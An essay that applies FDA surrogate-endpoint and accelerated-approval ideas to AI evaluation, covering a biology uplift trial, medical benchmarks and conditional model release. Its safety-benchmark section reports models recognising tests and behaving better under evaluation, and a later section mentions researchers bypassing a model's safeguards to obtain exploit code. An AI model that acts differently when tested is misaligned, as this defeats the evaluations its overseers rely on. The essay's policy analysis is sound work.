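This link is a judgement, and nobody has observed it. The middle half of the forecasters' original estimates of the outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasters were also badly wrong about the trial. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, and the virologists' was 40%. The trial could correct those predictions, but no experiment can check the outbreak estimates in the same way. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results.

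Researchers also cannot estimate trial-level surrogacy here. There are hardly any catastrophes to count, and there is no comparison group if a model becomes available everywhere at once. Waiting would not help much, because even a century of records could not reliably distinguish the forecasters' two scenarios. If the risk were 0.7% a year, a century would pass without such an outbreak about half the time. At 0.3% a year, that would happen about three-quarters of the time.

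### Medical advice, where the gap can be measured

Researchers can learn much more where the outcome is common. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial in which Andrew Bean and colleagues tested AI models as medical assistants for the general public. Given a complete case description in a single prompt, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. When people consulted the models in conversation, the figure was 34%, no better than for people without AI. Accuracy on what to do next, such as going to hospital or staying at home, fell from 56% to 44%.

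Raman and colleagues treat the gap as a sum, with one term for each assumption that holds in the benchmark and fails in real use:

performance in use − benchmark performance = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + …

They estimated the terms by dropping the assumptions one at a time:

| Conditions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Doctors write the description, in one prompt | 95% |
| Patients write the description, in one prompt | 83% |
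| Patients write, over several turns of conversation | 64% |
| Real users reach their own conclusions in the trial | 34% |

The first two drops total 31 percentage points. A benchmark that used patients' own words and whole conversations could close that part of the gap. The researchers attribute the other 30 points to what people did with the models' answers, which a benchmark can't measure without studying people. This split is rough, because the 30 points are whatever remained after the first two steps and include the effect of anything else that differed. The researchers also caution that figures from one trial may not apply elsewhere.

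They themselves draw on the medical literature about surrogates. They propose that developers test a benchmark's assumptions in stages, starting with cheap checks and using RCTs for the assumptions that matter most. If a surrogate fails, they recommend measuring the clinical outcome or finding a better surrogate. One of their examples is Jason Abaluck and colleagues' study of health workers who test patients for diseases such as malaria. The workers viewed notes written with AI help more favourably, but the AI did not make them better at deciding which patients needed a test.

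A benchmark can still be a good surrogate when a model's score falls from 95% on the test to 34% in real use. If every model lost the same 61 points, a model with a higher benchmark score would still give its users better results, and a developer could rely on the ranking. To find out whether the ranking holds, researchers would have to compare many models on both measures, as statisticians do with drugs. Even a correct diagnosis is only a surrogate for the patient's health.

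### Safety benchmarks and models that recognise tests

Capability evaluations measure something definite, such as correct answers. Safety evaluations test how a model behaves, and their connection to harm is often less certain. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks that researchers already knew about, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% tested single exchanges rather than conversations. The paper calls the typical score a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because researchers reduce an idea such as safety to a set of prompts, then reduce the model's responses to a number. It also points out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

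One proposed remedy is to multiply a model's failure rate by how often people make the request in real life. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests in the self-harm category and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Hate or toxicity requests are nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a large collection of real conversations. The formula therefore gives about 11 unrefused requests per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference that can't be seen from the refusal rates alone. These figures are closer to the outcome, but they count exposures to a bad answer, so researchers would still have to find out how often such an answer hurts anyone.

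An AI model may also recognise a test and behave better in it than in ordinary use, a problem with no close parallel in drug trials. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal representations of its Claude Sonnet 5 model appeared largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, though it had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from very low to low. It discussed the change in its August 2026 risk report and attributed it to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

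OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It advises readers to weigh the clean results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. If a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, running more tests of the same kind won't help, because they could all share the same error. More evaluation tasks likewise did not remove the bias of Schultzberg's AI judge. Developers would need to compare test results with behaviour in real use, or design tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use.

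### Which FDA class would each evaluation fit?

The FDA's classes of surrogate endpoints were not designed for AI, so placing evaluations in them is an inference. For catastrophic risks, no evaluation could count as a validated surrogate, because there are too few actual catastrophes to compare its results with.

The laboratory RCT comes closest to the "reasonably likely" class. The FDA accepts that this standard involves judgement, and all three groups of forecasters judged that greater success in the laboratory would mean a higher outbreak risk. But the FDA also requires solid evidence of the effect on the surrogate, which a trial with nine successes does not provide because it cannot rule out a large effect. The result also applies only to novices using models from mid-2025, much as the FDA accepts amyloid plaque as a surrogate for only one type of Alzheimer's drug.

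The biology question benchmarks fit neither class for current models. A low score may once have been reasonably likely to predict that a model gave novices little dangerous help, but a high score does not establish that a model gives them a lot. Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks have the same limitation. Models brought a fourfold gain on those tasks, but models from about the same period brought no detectable gain in finishing the core laboratory tasks.

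Safety benchmarks also fit neither class. Few have any measured connection to harm, and models' ability to recognise tests weakens the case for assuming one. The medical benchmark falls short today too, but it has a better chance of qualifying later. Patient outcomes are common enough to measure, so researchers could test across many models whether higher scores lead to better outcomes. An evaluation of this kind, like Schultzberg's customer support test, could in time become a validated surrogate for a particular use.

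## Could AI models be released while confirmatory studies run?

Under accelerated approval, patients can take a drug while its maker tests whether it helps them. Luca Righetti suggested a similar arrangement for AI in the February 2026 METR post about the laboratory trial of novices. An RCT can take many weeks, but AI companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing its training. Companies launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running.

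### Righetti's proposal

Righetti doesn't ask for an RCT before every release. Companies would keep assessing each new model with benchmarks while researchers ran RCTs, perhaps twice a year at first, to check whether the benchmarks predict what people can do with the models.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. A developer can reuse a benchmark on later models, but models often outscore experts on it within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, and the laboratory trial occupied a team of four for more than a year.

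The proposal applies only if the developer can meaningfully reverse a release. If a trial finds more danger than the benchmarks suggested, the developer must still be able to tighten the model's safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely, but not when the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away. Safeguards can take months to build, so developers would have to prepare them before the results arrive.

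Under drug law, a confirmatory trial tests the particular drug that the FDA has approved, whereas Righetti's trials would test the evaluation. A bad result in one of Righetti's trials would cast doubt on every model that a company had released based on that evaluation, including models that were never in a trial.

The evidence would also build up slowly. Statisticians need many interventions to estimate trial-level surrogacy, and two trials a year with three models in each would supply only six interventions annually. By the time researchers had enough, the earliest models would be several generations old and perhaps no longer comparable with new ones.

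### Is AI too different from drugs?

In its general form, FDA regulation requires a company to test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the next step. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that this approach depends on conditions that AI may not meet.

One condition is a clearly defined product. A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can pool data from thousands of patients who took it. Developers and their customers keep changing AI models by training them further or connecting them to new tools, and any such change can alter the risk. A regulator would have to decide when a changed model needs a new review and whether evidence about the old version still applies. A model can also be dangerous before release because someone might steal it, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused.

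Regulators also need to know what harms to look for. Liver damage is a familiar side effect of drugs, and doctors know how to measure it and what it leads to. For AI, experts may be unable to assign probabilities to the harms they can list, and other harms may exist that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

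Harm from an AI model may spread well beyond the people who use it. A country with strict rules could be harmed by a model developed under weaker rules elsewhere, so Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. The FDA's system took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government act only after a drug was on sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell cite surrogate endpoints as a later product of the FDA's experience, though they don't propose them for AI. AI regulators could learn in the same way from lighter rules, such as a duty to report incidents. Enforcement may also be feasible if training a frontier model remains so expensive that only a few companies can do it, in large data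 centres that are hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that with this gradual approach, a catastrophe might come before regulators have learned enough.

The uncertainty about harms is the most serious of these objections for a conditional release. A regulator can write a rule about which changes count as a new model, even if the rule is imperfect. But a confirmatory study needs an outcome that researchers know how to measure.

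The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale, when the company needs its permission, and much less afterwards. That is a reason not to release AI models first and test them later. The best reply is that a company will also need permission for its next product, a point Carpenter and Ezell make about drug companies, which earn more from new drugs than from old ones. AI companies release models far more often, so their incentive to comply could be stronger, but only if a regulator has legal authority over the next release.

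The second lesson is that a regulator has to assess benefits together with risks. The institute argues that AI policy has concentrated on risks, leaving no clear evidence of benefits to weigh against them. One could object that a general-purpose model has no single use to test. The institute largely agrees, and considers the FDA's methods better suited to particular applications than to the underlying models. A regulator could still ask for evidence about one important use of such a model.

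### Need, restrictions, studies and deadlines

Accelerated approval requires a serious illness and a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. Computer security may be the closest equivalent in AI, because defenders want to find software flaws before attackers do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model finds and exploits such flaws more effectively than any other model. A developer could argue that hospitals or banks need a model like this now. Most releases have no comparable justification, and a model that is just better at office work would not qualify.

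Developers and the US government already restrict who can use some models. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive work, and sold a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework for such releases. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

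Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration finalised the framework in August but still had not published it in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

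These restrictions resemble the FDA's limits on who may distribute a drug, but the order does not require a later study to confirm that the benchmark was right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside validation. Because the benchmark is classified, most outside researchers cannot check whether it predicts real attacks.

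The FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be underway before approval. Its draft guidance doesn't specify how many patients must have enrolled, according to *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. But in March 2024 the agency rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of the enrolment status of its confirmatory trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*. Starting confirmatory studies early would be at least as useful for AI, because once a model is public, researchers may struggle to keep the comparison group from using it. Preparing the first laboratory trial also took much longer than the eight-week experiment itself.

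AI studies would need much shorter deadlines than drug trials. Cancer drugs still take years to move from accelerated to full approval, and a developer would replace its model several times in that period. The rule for a missed deadline matters too. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, should have to evaluate the most capable models before release. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this requirement would be weakest when the evaluators were most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

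The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if its maker neglects the confirmatory trial, but drug companies have often finished these trials late. A deadline for confirmatory studies of AI models would therefore need a penalty that the regulator is willing to use.

### The withdrawals of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used its export control powers. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping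 US Order* (2026).

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same, but it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more requests that are harmless.

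The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs the model on computers it owns or rents, whereas Makena's withdrawal took years. The developer can also correct a fault and restore the model within weeks. But withdrawing a model can't undo what users have already learned from it, and a sudden withdrawal disrupts everyone who relies on it.

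The episode is poor evidence that the government can withdraw models fairly. No confirmatory study had failed, and *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that the decision didn't rest on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

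In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) objects that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Londoño thinks companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests would probably face retaliation, and that an administration could use the same discretion to punish companies it dislikes. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) also calls the framework voluntary "in name only."

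The best reply is Londoño's own concession that under a vetting system created by Congress, the government would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. The objection is therefore stronger against the government's improvised action than against conditional approval under a statute. Londoño still considers FDA-style approval too heavy-handed for AI. A statute also would not remove all discretion, as the FDA's disputed approval of eteplirsen shows. A regulator could limit that discretion by stating in advance exactly which result would end a release.

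### Models with published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. The developer can't recall the copies, and others can remove the model's safeguards. Khan adds that the developer can't observe incidents either, so a duty to report them would not work. Such a release therefore fails Righetti's condition of reversibility, and neither restrictions on use nor withdrawal would work.

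The US framework doesn't fill this gap. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. It also relies on voluntary cooperation, which Chinese developers of open models have little reason to offer.

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could first offer the model only through its own service, then publish the weights once the confirmatory study succeeds. This would delay open release by months, but the developer could still withdraw the model while the evidence was weakest. Withdrawing it would not help if someone had already stolen the weights.

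### A hypothetical conditional release

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a model that outscores experts on biology benchmarks. The developer keeps the weights private, gives verified vaccine researchers access to the model's full biology abilities, and gives the public a version that blocks dangerous questions.

| Part of the release | Hypothetical condition |
|---|---|
| Unmet need | The model solves vaccine research problems that available models cannot |
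| Proxy | In a short study before release, novices using the public version plan laboratory work about as well as novices with only the internet |
| Confirmatory outcome | The share of novices who finish three core laboratory tasks in an RCT, with 100 people in each group |
| Study underway | Enrolment begins before release |
| Deadline | The researchers report the results within six months of release |
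| Trigger for withdrawal | The results are late, or they cannot rule out an increase of 10 percentage points in the share who finish |
| Withdrawal | The developer suspends public access until it has tightened the safeguards and a new test supports them |

If nine people finish with the model and five without it, the difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval extends above 11 percentage points. That exceeds the 10-point limit, so the developer has to withdraw the model. If five people finish in each group, the upper end of the interval is below 7 points and the release can continue. The 10-point limit is half the gap that led forecasters to roughly double their estimate of the outbreak risk.

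Under this trigger, the developer gains nothing from a small trial, which would probably produce too wide an interval to rule out the increase.

The conditions of release would also have to cover the model's successors. Otherwise the developer could escape them by replacing the model after five months. A third group in the trial could use the model without its safeguards, to show how dangerous it would be if users bypassed them. Even a successful trial would leave the risk of an outbreak uncertain.

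### Outcomes that nobody may test

Researchers can't ask novices to build a dangerous virus to see how many succeed. Accelerated approval depends on a feasible confirmatory trial, so it offers little help here.

The agency has another rule for some drugs of this kind. Doctors can't poison volunteers with a nerve agent to test an antidote, so the animal rule allows animal studies to supply the evidence of effectiveness. The FDA (2002) adopted it for treatments against lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear substances. The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* says the results must make a benefit in humans "reasonably likely", the same phrase Congress uses for accelerated approval. The company must still show in humans that the drug is safe.

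The rule has four main requirements:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
- The drug works in more than one animal species expected to respond as humans would, or in one species that researchers have studied especially well.
- The outcome in animals is clearly related to the desired benefit in humans.
- Researchers know enough about how the drug behaves in the body to choose an effective human dose.

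Applying this rule to AI is an inference that neither Righetti nor Carpenter and Ezell propose. It may be a closer match than accelerated approval for catastrophic misuse, because it requires several kinds of indirect evidence when direct evidence is impossible. Evaluators would first have to explain which steps an attacker must complete and where a model could help. They could then test those steps in more than one way, for example with a laboratory trial using harmless materials and a separate planning study. Matching the participants' skill, time and tools to those of a real attacker would be the equivalent of choosing a dose. Developers could still measure directly how often their safeguards fail in ordinary use, much as drug companies must test safety in people.

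The laboratory trial of novices already meets part of this standard, since its tasks mimic the steps for producing a virus. The match between test and reality is much weaker for AI systems that might cause harm on their own. Researchers can choose an animal species because its biology resembles ours in the relevant way, but they have no comparable reason to expect a model that detects a test to behave the same way outside it.
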